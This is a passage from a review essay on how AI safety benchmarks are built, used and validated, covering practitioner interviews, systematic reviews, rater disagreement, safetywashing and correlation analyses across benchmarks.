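People who build and use benchmarks rarely make that larger claim. In interviews, they say scores help them compare models and notice when one has got worse, but they seldom say scores are enough to decide whether a product is safe to release. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used AI benchmarks of any kind, or had decided against using them, for *More than Marketing?* (2024). Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people who tested language-model products for harms such as stereotyping or demeaning a social group for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025).

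| Study | Participants | Dates | Limits of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Tang and colleagues | Four in industry, one in academia | November 2025 to January 2026 | Very small; mainly the researchers' own contacts and people who answered social media posts |
| Hardy and colleagues | Eight in research, eight in product work, three in policy | September 2024 | All in the United States; 16 men; few who had rejected benchmarks |
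| Harvey and colleagues | Mostly staff of large technology companies and AI startups | June to August 2024 | North America and Europe, in English; 73 cold emails led to one interview |

All three teams worked from a list of topics, asked follow-up questions freely and then sorted passages from the transcripts into themes. This is a good way to learn about motives, constraints and working habits, since often only the developer knows why a test never got an update. It can't show how common a habit is. For example, four of the five safety benchmark developers had not updated their benchmarks since publication. Even if those five had been chosen at random, which they were not, the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Harvey and colleagues think their own sample probably leans towards people who had had trouble with public tests. Interviews also can't establish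 whether a score is valid, because a developer can misjudge a test.

### Good for comparing, weak for deciding

All participants in the study by Hardy and colleagues used benchmarks to compare models. Such comparisons were often enough for academics. The leader of one AI team said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy work wanted to know whether a model was good enough, which a ranking can't show. One software developer said they had never seen anyone base a decision about launching a product on a benchmark.

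Not everyone had that developer's experience. The researchers labelled ten interview passages as describing decisions made directly from a benchmark result, and another 14 as describing decisions that a result influenced (these are counts of passages, not people). Bad scores had more effect than good ones. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, but a high score did not guarantee a release. This fits the warning from AILuminate's builders that their test can reveal a problem but can't show that a system is safe.

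Participants mostly attributed benchmarks' shortcomings to the gap between the test and the model's eventual use. One builder of internal safety tests found public tests unsuitable because his company defined safety by its own policy. A researcher working on medical AI said that multiple-choice scores did not reflect how models performed in clinics. A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people. On that view, benchmarks are better for comparing two versions of one model than for comparing rival products, which is what buyers mostly want to compare.

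All 12 practitioners in the study by Harvey and colleagues had passed over public tests that did not fit their product, and half were uncomfortable using public datasets at all because models might have trained on them. One said that after getting a number, they had to decide "when will this number become problematic?" Another's company wanted a short list of perhaps 30 cases that must never fail, as in ordinary software testing, but the practitioner could not see how to get one from a large benchmark. None reported rejecting a test because its results were unreliable, and most had already ruled tests out because of validity or fit.

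In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo, one of Hardy's co-authors, argues that researchers and product teams may disagree about benchmarks because they use them for different things. Many of the practitioners in both studies built their own tests. Hardy's participants also wanted people to try the models directly, though many found this too expensive to do on a large scale.

### What safety benchmark developers hoped for

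Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers, labelled P1 to P5, who had worked on subjects including toxicity, bias and mental health. The developers saw safety benchmarks as tools for tracking progress, comparing companies' models and improving a model in small steps. P5 also hoped that benchmarks could be used to hold companies to account independently of the companies' own development work, and might one day help put regulations into practice.

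In practice, however, the participants in industry said that their companies needed safety evaluations for consequential decisions but relied on internal testing, which drew on deliberate attacks, user logs and user feedback, rather than published benchmarks. P3 had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other developers had adopted it. P3 and P4 had both tailored or piloted benchmarks with clients, but neither knew how widely others used their work.

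P1 suspected that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", so that they can say their product is fine. A venture capitalist in Hardy's study said that AI benchmarks in general had "become like propaganda". These are perceptions, and neither study investigated what companies intended. A company could also publish a sound test for publicity. P5 had often found safety benchmarks "quite lacking" and thought they could give developers a false sense of safety, a concern that applies whatever a company's motives.

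Internal evaluations may suit a product better, but most of the evidence for this comes from people who build or use them. Outsiders usually can't inspect the prompts, the scoring or the results. Li, Tang and colleagues ask companies to publish at least a general description of their methods. This would help, but it would not let anyone repeat the test.

### When raters disagree about harm

Many benchmarks depend on people to label examples as harmful or harmless, or to check that a judge model does so correctly. P2 organised repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling for a mental health benchmark, because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. P1 and P2 treated such disagreement as a problem to solve, but P5 considered it a natural result of asking people with different values and backgrounds, and wanted benchmarks to cover the full range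 of their views.

The two readings have different consequences for a single score. Suppose a response really is harmful and each rater, working independently, recognises this 80% of the time. A majority vote of three raters will be right about 90% of the time, and a vote of eleven about 99%. More raters and better training then bring the score closer to the truth. But suppose 60% of people sincerely find a joke harmful and 40% do not. A thousand raters would measure that split precisely but would not remove it. A majority vote would label the joke harmful, and the score would reflect the majority's standard. The developer should then publish the spread of opinion, or at least say whose standard the score applies.

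The best evidence that experts really disagree comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. This figure would also be low if the responses were all of similar quality, so the pattern of disagreement is more informative. One scale asked how clearly a response set out the limits of the AI. Psychiatrist A gave 170 responses a 4 on this scale, and Psychiatrist C gave 163 of them a 2. C explained afterwards that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. A was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

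Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist considered right. The rubric's author could have removed much of the gap by specifying whether the reminder was necessary, but would then have been settling a dispute about how chatbots should behave. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how divided the profession is. They disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about responses concerning ADHD.

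A larger study gives more mixed support. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, many of them chosen to be borderline, from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people lower ones. However, the raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits, so separate scores for different social groups would probably capture only a small part of the disagreement.

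Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, reanalysed the same ratings and found that many raters also disagreed with themselves. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

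The more consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Careful people may see more harm, but the gap could also arise because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues add a third possibility, that raters understand the criterion differently and each applies their own definition consistently. The psychiatrists' ratings of AI limits seem partly to fit this explanation. A developer can detect self-contradiction by repeating some items, but has to ask raters what they meant to find out whether their definitions differ.

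Disagreement is sometimes smaller. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports generally strong agreement between people who rated AI responses for harm, with most disputes between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". Even these small disputes matter if the threshold for an unsafe response falls between those two categories. Replacing people with models doesn't remove the disagreement. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples they rated from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and a developer who uses only one judge model won't see such conflicts.

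### Why few developers maintain their benchmarks

The developers in the study by Li, Tang and colleagues knew that safety tests go out of date. P1 mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, and P2 described "playing catch up" with online communities that find new ways around safeguards. But the developers worried more about contamination, saturation and Goodhart's law, even though the interviewers tried to keep the discussion on changes in what counts as harmful.

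Only P1 regularly updated his benchmark. He estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published and treated updates as ongoing work. The other four had no plans for updates. P3 had intended to make improvements but lost the incentive when no feedback came. P2 needed fresh data, which is hard to obtain in mental health. Without feedback, developers don't learn what needs fixing and have no evidence that anyone would benefit if they fixed it.

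Academics get little career credit for work on benchmarks. A PhD student told Hardy and colleagues that machine learning depends on benchmarks, yet conferences will probably reject a paper that presents a new one without a new method. Revising an old benchmark presumably gives a researcher even less to publish. Institutions may be better than individuals at updating benchmarks. MLCommons, for example, took its safety benchmark from version 0.5 to version 1.0 within 2024. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that bodies such as NIST could collect information on who uses a benchmark and pass it to the developers. They also want shared rules for retiring old benchmarks.

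Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, use history to explain why the field rewards people for beating benchmarks. They studied three episodes rather than conducting interviews, and chose each because it marked a shift towards competition. None of the episodes concerns safety, and Orr and Kang acknowledge that their selection leaves out other parts of the history.

The first episode began around 1960, when researchers at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people and shared them with other laboratories. A method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy reached only 19.6% on these characters. Bill Highleyman, one of the researchers, warned that the collection was too incomplete to be a proper standard, but it became one because it was available. The second episode came in the 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, resumed funding AI after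 a period of broken promises. It required common tasks and tests run by NIST, so that funders no longer had to take researchers' word for their progress. Both episodes show the advantages of a shared test and how easily people forget its limits.

The third was the Netflix Prize, which in 2006 offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than Netflix's own system. A team succeeded in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the winning model because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then Netflix had also begun streaming films and could observe what people watched, so the winning score accurately measured skill at predicting star ratings, which no longer mattered much. Changing the task halfway through would have been unfair to the contestants. Safety benchmark developers face a milder version of this problem,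 because every update makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

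## What systematic reviews of benchmarks find

Interviews with a few dozen people cannot show how common these problems are. Several research teams have collected benchmark papers on a larger scale and recorded what each benchmark does. They found that most safety benchmarks test for familiar risks in a single exchange and report how often a model passes. Their counts are good evidence of how people build and document benchmarks, but weaker evidence of how inaccurate the scores are.

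### What 210 safety benchmarks have in common

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks. They searched major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and a large library of preprints, for papers with "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "adversarial" in the title or abstract. They then read the abstracts and kept English-language papers that introduced a safety benchmark. They counted any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety, so the collection ranges from refusal tests for chatbots to CARNOVEL, which tests self-driving systems in unfamiliar conditions.

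Two researchers first tried out the coding scheme on ten items. All the researchers then divided up the work, and a second person checked each entry. The team coded benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped revealing new kinds of practice. This happened after about 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for risks that their designers already knew about and could specify in advance. ToxiGen, for example, uses prepared prompts to measure a well-documented problem, abusive text about social groups. A good result may be sound evidence about that kind of abuse, but it is not valid evidence of safety in general, because the test cannot reveal a failure that nobody thought of. Another 33 look for new forms of a familiar risk, as GPTFuzz does by automatically varying the wording of attacks. Five cover problems that researchers know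 from other areas of machine learning but usually overlook in safety testing. Only two look for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. One, LLMArena, revealed herd behaviour among interacting models. Only 72 of the 210 include an explicit statement of which risks they leave out.

Almost as many benchmarks, 166 (79%), rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail scoring. HarmBench, for example, reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a model to do something harmful. It counts a success involving copyright violations the same as one involving chemical or biological weapons, so a developer could halve the rate by fixing the copyright failures alone. Yu and colleagues also object to calling such a rate a probability of unsafe behaviour, since it describes only the prompts in the test. They propose formulas for converting it into an estimate of real-world risk.

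Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those justify their grades. Without a justification, nobody can tell whether a 4 on a five-point scale is twice as bad as a 2 or a hundred times as bad, so an average of the grades has no clear meaning. MedSafetyBench based its grades on professional standards, while StrongREJECT relied on its designers' judgement. It is debatable whether StrongREJECT belongs among the 36, because its scale measures how specific and convincing an answer is rather than how much damage the answer could do.

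In 143 benchmarks (68%), the model answers one isolated question at a time. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a short story about a doctor with two patients, one slim and one obese, and asks which has had healthy habits recently. A model that avoids the stereotype here might still rely on it halfway through a long conversation about a real patient's symptoms. Single-question tests also miss harms that build up gradually, such as manipulation.

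Finally, 79 benchmarks (38%) clearly ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. RealToxicityPrompts, which rates text with an automatic toxicity score, does not. The relationship between that score and harm is unknown, so if a model's score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users do not necessarily see half as much harm. AIR-Bench 2024 is better grounded because it draws on eight government regulations and 16 company policies. But when Yu and colleagues compared it with a 37-item checklist based on their own recommendations, it fully met seven items, partly met 15 and did not meet 15. For instance, it reports refusal rates without confidence intervals.

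### A larger review, mostly of capability tests

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189. A language model then screened out papers that did not seem to introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522, and the experts chose the final 445 by hand. In a trial on 50 papers, the model kept eight of the nine that a human would have kept.

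Most of these benchmarks measure capabilities. Reasoning benchmarks make up 18.5% of the sample, and alignment benchmarks, the category closest to safety, make up 8.1%, or about 36 benchmarks. Some news coverage missed this, including Quinn's *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks*, which described the sample as more than 440 "AI safety benchmarks".

About 78% of the papers define what they measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, and "harmlessness" is a typical example. A benchmark can define harmlessness precisely and still use a definition that other researchers reject, so two tests with the same name may measure different things. An Oxford Internet Institute press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), therefore goes too far when it describes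 around half of the benchmarks as measuring abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean".

Many designers also choose questions from whatever is easily available, which statisticians call convenience sampling. In 12.3% of cases they did only this, and in another 27.0% they did it in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

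Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This omission matters most at the top of a leaderboard, where scores are close together. If two models score 90% and 91% on 1,000 prompts, their order could easily reverse on another 1,000, because the standard error of the gap is about 1.3 percentage points. A gap between 90% and 70% would be much too large to be due to chance.

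Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations. The right-hand column below applies them to Refusal-10, the invented ten-prompt test.

| Recommendation | What Refusal-10's author would do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Say what counts as practical help and what the test leaves out |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Make sure that the judge does not reward apologies |
| Build a representative set of tasks | Plan the range of harms first, then write requests in several wordings |
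| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Name any older benchmark that supplied requests, and explain the changes |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some of the requests secret |
| Use statistics to compare models | Publish a margin of error with the 90% |
| Analyse errors | Read the failures and look for a common cause |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why refusing these requests should reduce harm |

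They do not expect every benchmark to follow all eight. Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose designers did no error analysis and kept no questions secret. Contamination has probably raised its scores over time. They still consider it "generally valid" for measuring performance on school mathematics, though not necessarily for reasoning in general.

### Why the same faults persist

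In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) look for the causes of benchmarks' faults in the institutions that produce and use them. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but wrote in a personal capacity. They started from well-known critiques of benchmarking, followed the references and later citations, and ended with about 100 papers from 2014 to 2024. This method is good for collecting explanations, but it cannot show how common a fault is, because a paper had to criticise benchmarks to be included.

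Commercial incentives are one explanation. Companies use high scores to attract customers and investors, and many benchmarks began in industry and cover tasks that could make money. Researchers also gain more from publishing a new model than from evaluating one thoroughly. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and tests that need a lot of data and computing power suit the companies that have both.

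But commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. Bean and colleagues found that about half of the benchmarks in their sample came from purely academic teams and only 33 from teams entirely in industry. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), an earlier review of open safety datasets, likewise found that most came from academia. It also found that developers used only a small fraction of these datasets when they released new models.

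Citation habits affect both academics and companies. Researchers often introduce a benchmark together with a new model. If the model becomes popular, others use the same benchmark to compare their results with the model's, even if its designers never meant it to become a standard. Reviewers then expect results on it, and a newer test that fits the task better has trouble getting noticed. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 3,765 benchmarks that found only a small minority had come into wide use. They call this pattern path dependence, meaning that early choices limit later ones, and warn policymakers against judging a benchmark by its citations. For example, AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 citations but never went through peer review, according to *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks.

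Such successes are unusual. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) finds that papers introducing safety benchmarks have less influence on average than other papers on language-model safety, by all five of its measures. Their code also has about 55 fewer "stars" (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. This fits the complaint in interviews that benchmark work earns little credit. But among papers on jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), the benchmark papers did better than the others on several measures.

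Benchmark users also want different things, as the interviews showed, and regulators in particular need to know how a system will affect people. In medicine, a study cited by Eriksson and colleagues compared existing benchmarks with what clinicians wanted from AI and found none for the tasks clinicians most urgently requested. Eriksson's team concludes that benchmarks cannot yet be the only or main source of the assurances policymakers want. The team calls for standard ways to judge whether a benchmark deserves trust, which schemes such as BetterBench and BenchRisk are attempts to provide.

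These explanations are plausible, but the review does not test them against each other. A stronger test could compare the quality of benchmarks from companies and universities, or follow what happens after a conference starts to reward maintenance.

### Where the reviews agree and how their samples differ

| Review | What it covers | How the researchers chose the material |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 210 benchmarks of safety in a broad sense | Keyword search, then coding until no new patterns appeared |
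| Bean and colleagues | 445 language-model benchmarks, mostly of capability | Keyword search in six conferences, then screening by a model and by experts |
| Solanke | 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 | A catalogue with separate entries for benchmarks and metrics |
| Eriksson and colleagues | About 100 papers that criticise benchmarks | References and citations, starting from well-known critiques |

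All four find that researchers often give a weak account of how a score relates to what it is supposed to measure. Solanke gives an example of two metrics with similar names. The "safe score" in the NESSiE benchmark records whether a model withholds forbidden information, while the safety score in MedSafetyBench is a weighted measure of medical safety. A reader who sees both numbers in a table has no reason to suspect that they measure different things. Solanke also found that 165 of the 195 benchmarks were only in English. The code repositories of 137 were stale, which suggests that the four interviewees who had stopped updating their benchmarks were not unusual.

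Some of the reviews' findings appear to disagree because they answer different questions. Yu and colleagues report that 94% of safety benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, whereas Bean and colleagues found statistics in only 16% of their sample. But most of the benchmarks in the 94% do so with a disclaimer that results may vary, which is much easier than calculating by how much. Similarly, 53.4% of the papers in Bean's sample offer some evidence that their benchmark is valid, while 38% of those in Yu's ground their benchmark in an outside standard. Designers can argue for a measure without citing such a standard, so these figures do not show that safety benchmarks are worse than capability benchmarks.

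The reviews are also less independent than they look. Yu's and Bean's teams searched several of the same conferences and probably read some of the same papers, and Yu's team cites Bean's results to support its own. None of the reviews covers the unpublished internal tests that many practitioners said they relied on, which may be better or worse than the benchmarks reviewed.

### What the counts cannot show

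Trained reviewers often disagree about how to classify a paper. Two of Bean's reviewers independently read each of 46 papers. They agreed 95% of the time on whether the benchmark was publicly available, but only 49% of the time on whether its definition was contested and 38% on how its authors had chosen the tasks. They agreed 54% of the time on whether the paper defined its subject at all, which after correction for chance is 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The shares of papers with definitions, contested definitions and convenience samples are therefore rough. The 16% figure may be more reliable, since a confidence interval is easier to spot than a contested concept, but the published agreement rates do not include that item.

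Yu's team published its coding of every benchmark, so others can check it. Many entries are "partial" instead of yes or no. The 79% for pass-or-fail scoring includes partial entries and would drop to roughly half without them, while the 38% for grounding in an outside framework excludes them. Both choices make the field look worse. UnQover, a test of stereotypes in question answering, appears twice under different references, and the two rows differ in three columns. If both rows describe the same benchmark, they are an accidental test of the coding's reliability.

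Some errors may instead make the field look better than it is. Yu and colleagues code the bias tests CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias as grounded in an established framework. Yet Eriksson and colleagues cite a close analysis of four bias tests, including these two, that found severe weaknesses in how all four defined what they measured. A benchmark can take its categories from a respected source and still not define "stereotype".

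The way Yu's team chose its sample also limits what the percentages mean. The team stopped adding benchmarks when new patterns no longer appeared, which is a sensible way to find out what kinds of practice exist but does not produce a representative sample. Because the 210 benchmarks were not drawn at random, nobody can calculate a margin of error for the 81% figure, which would have been about five points either way in a random sample of that size. The collection also includes a 2017 paper on children's rights and data ethics, which is hard to regard as a benchmark. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as "indicative trends" rather than precise measurements.

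Even perfect coding would record only what a paper says and how its test works. A designer may have good reasons for a measure and leave them out for lack of space, so a missing justification does not prove that the measure is invalid. A well-documented benchmark can also give misleading scores. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but had learned to recognise the chest drains that many of these patients had already received as treatment. When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%. A reviewer might have found little to criticise in the original test, because the diagnosis was clearly defined and the images came from real patients.

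## What statistical analysis of scores reveals about what they measure

The model that had learned to recognise chest drains seemed sound until it was tested on a changed set of images. Scores can also reveal a problem without an experiment, if enough models have been scored on enough tests. Researchers who compared how different tests rank the same models found that many safety scores rise or fall with capability, that tests of the same concept often disagree, and that a single total score can combine several tendencies. Such comparisons are better at detecting these patterns than at explaining why they occur.

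### Safetywashing and the capability component

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave a name to the practice of presenting general gains in capability as gains in safety. A company might train a larger model, find that it does better on a truthfulness test, and advertise this as safety progress without having done anything about safety in particular. To find out which tests allow this, the researchers worked in five steps:

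1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K.
2. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more merely because its scores were more spread out.
3. They found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and here it serves as the capability component.
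4. They calculated that sum for each model, which gave its capability score.
5. They ranked the models by capability score and again by safety score, with every safety test arranged so that higher meant safer, and correlated the two rankings.

An invented example has two capability tests and three models. After rescaling, Model X scores 1.22 and 1.00, Model Y scores 0 and 0.37, and Model Z scores −1.22 and −1.37. The component gives both tests a weight of about 0.71, so the models' capability scores are 1.57, 0.26 and −1.83. A safety test that also ranks the models X, Y, Z has a capability correlation of 1. The correlation is 0.5 if the safety test ranks them Y, X, Z, and −1 if it ranks them Z, Y, X.

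In the real data, the component accounted for 71% of the variation in the 12 capability scores, so one number summarised them fairly well. The average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 0.68, which gives an idea of what counts as high. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

| Benchmark | What a high safety score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
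| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that a judge model rates highly | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answers correctly when the passage settles the question | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
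| Human jailbreaks | Resists attacks that people have written | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoids stereotypes when the passage leaves the question open | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves well in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with models' general capabilities. The amount of computation used to train a model often predicted its safety scores just as well, with a correlation of 0.83 for TruthfulQA. More capable models were better at recognising what is right on ETHICS but behaved no better in MACHIAVELLI's games. This suggests that tests of moral knowledge measure capability and tests of conduct don't, though Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this kind of rule without calculating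 a benchmark's correlation.

A developer can't improve a model's safety score on WMDP by making the model more capable, so the researchers consider the benchmark safe from safetywashing. But its correlation with capability, −0.88, is as strong as one of 0.88, so WMDP is no more separate from capability than ETHICS is. It measures a dangerous capability, as its builders intended, and the safety score falls as that capability rises. The researchers also point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. One that scored models at random would have a capability correlation near zero.

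### When safety really does improve with capability

Schoolchildren's vocabulary and arithmetic both improve with age, so scores on the two correlate strongly across a whole school, even though the vocabulary test doesn't measure arithmetic. Similarly, TruthfulQA scores might rise with capability because the test is a general knowledge quiz, because more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, or because the companies that can afford the largest models also spend the most on safety training.

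Ren and colleagues accept part of this. They write that if a test captures a real safety property and correlates strongly with capability, that property will probably improve as models grow, so safety researchers should work on something else. This is reasonable advice even when the test is valid, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that a high correlation shows a benchmark is measuring capability.

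One way to tell the explanations apart is to split a score into its parts. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so that a well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. For the answer that the model chooses, this score is the sum of two terms:

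Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

averaged over the levels of confidence. Lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. An overconfident model that is right 90% of the time and always says 99% scores about 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The Brier score therefore ranks the overconfident model first. Across chat models, good Brier scores correlated with accuracy on MMLU at 0.96. When Ren and colleagues used only the first term, or rather its square root, the correlation fell to 0.20. Calibration itself had little to do with capability, and most of the original correlation came from the second term.

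A control test can also help show what a benchmark measures. In the disambiguated half of BBQ, the passage contains the answer, so a model that reads poorly fails whether or not it is biased. BBQ includes this half for comparison with the ambiguous half. Scores on the disambiguated half correlate with capability at 0.77, and scores on the ambiguous half at −0.37. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for nonetheless reporting the disambiguated half as a safety result. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and other disturbances to ordinary language questions, correlated with capability at 0.66. The same types of question without the disturbances correlated at 0.62, so the disturbances hardly changed what the test measured.

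A more direct approach would be to train one copy of a model to admit uncertainty, leave another copy alone, and check that the two still do equally well on capability tests. If their TruthfulQA scores then differed, the benchmark would be responding to something other than capability. The researcher would also need to check whether the trained copy told fewer falsehoods in ordinary conversation, because it might only have learned to pass the benchmark. Ren and colleagues discuss a rule of comparing safety methods only on the same model, but they expect people to ignore it once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer metrics that exclude capability by design, such as the first term of the Brier score.

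### Fifty-six benchmarks compared with one another

Whether safety tests correlate with capability and whether they agree with each other are separate questions. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined both in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured. Seventeen tested four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), detection of unsafe text, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias.

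The researchers first removed eight benchmarks that ranked models unreliably. Four were saturated, and four depended too much on whether a model formatted its answer as expected. One of the latter four told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of its questions asked for a route with two steps, such as "west north". On those questions, 47 of the models scored zero. The researchers then correlated the model rankings from every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. They used a looser version of Campbell and Fiske's design because nobody has built benchmarks that measure every trait by every method.

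Scores on different tests of the same capability usually agreed, but scores on tests of the same safety concept agreed much less, with average correlations 0.29 lower. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text, these correlations were often close to zero or negative. A buyer who chose a model for its high rank on one bias benchmark could find it near the bottom of another.

Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, because a concept like bias may be an index of parts that need not correlate, like the Apgar score, which adds up five separate signs of a newborn's health. But many benchmark papers don't say clearly what the parts of their concept are.

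The discriminant results were poor for capability as well. Two tests of different capability concepts agreed as closely as two tests of the same one, except for summarisation, so the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" barely distinguish the tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts, by 0.04 on average, ignoring sign. This supports Ren's suspicion, but the difference is small. The team also didn't remove the general capability component before comparing the tests, so some of these safety tests may resemble capability tests only because scores on both vary with the model's overall strength.

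Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. A leaderboard that includes only refusal tests therefore rewards models for being unhelpful.

#### Agreement that comes from the method

A "gender bias" score depended more on which benchmark it came from than on gender. Scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated much more highly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, and the average difference between the correlations was 0.72. If the tests measured gender bias and racial bias, two gender tests from different benchmarks should have agreed better than a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark.

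The team also found that tests agreed more if both used a judge model or neither did, and that measuring the same concept made no difference once the analysis controlled for this. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the analysis covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and only refusal had any tests that used a judge model. Sorting the tests by whether they use a judge is therefore almost the same as separating refusal from capability. When the team distinguished three formats instead of two, concept and format both mattered, and format had about twice the effect.

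Desai and colleagues also tested suspicions about particular benchmarks. Accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ had a correlation with reasoning tests that was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias tests (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Answering "John" may reflect a stereotype or just careless reading. This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

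A fairness test from the DecodingTrust collection has a similar fault. Models must guess whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their race, gender, age and education, and they lose points for guessing differently for different groups. A model can therefore score worse if its guesses reflect actual inequality more accurately. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, correlated far more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any type of capability test, so it passed the same check easily.

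Eight of the nine main results held when the researchers repeated the analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. The gap in agreement between capability and safety tests grew from 0.21 to 0.38. The conflict between refusal and over-refusal seems to have eased, from −0.51 to −0.30, though each group is small.

### Item response theory

Rankings use only each model's total, so they ignore which items it passed. Item response theory, which exam boards have used for decades, analyses every answer. Its common two-parameter form is

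P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the chance that a model gives the safe response to an item. The model's level on the trait is θ, called its ability even when the trait is a tendency to refuse. The difficulty b is the ability at which a model passes the item half the time. The discrimination a says how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. (In NIST's simpler formula, which has no discrimination term, the letter a stood for ability.)

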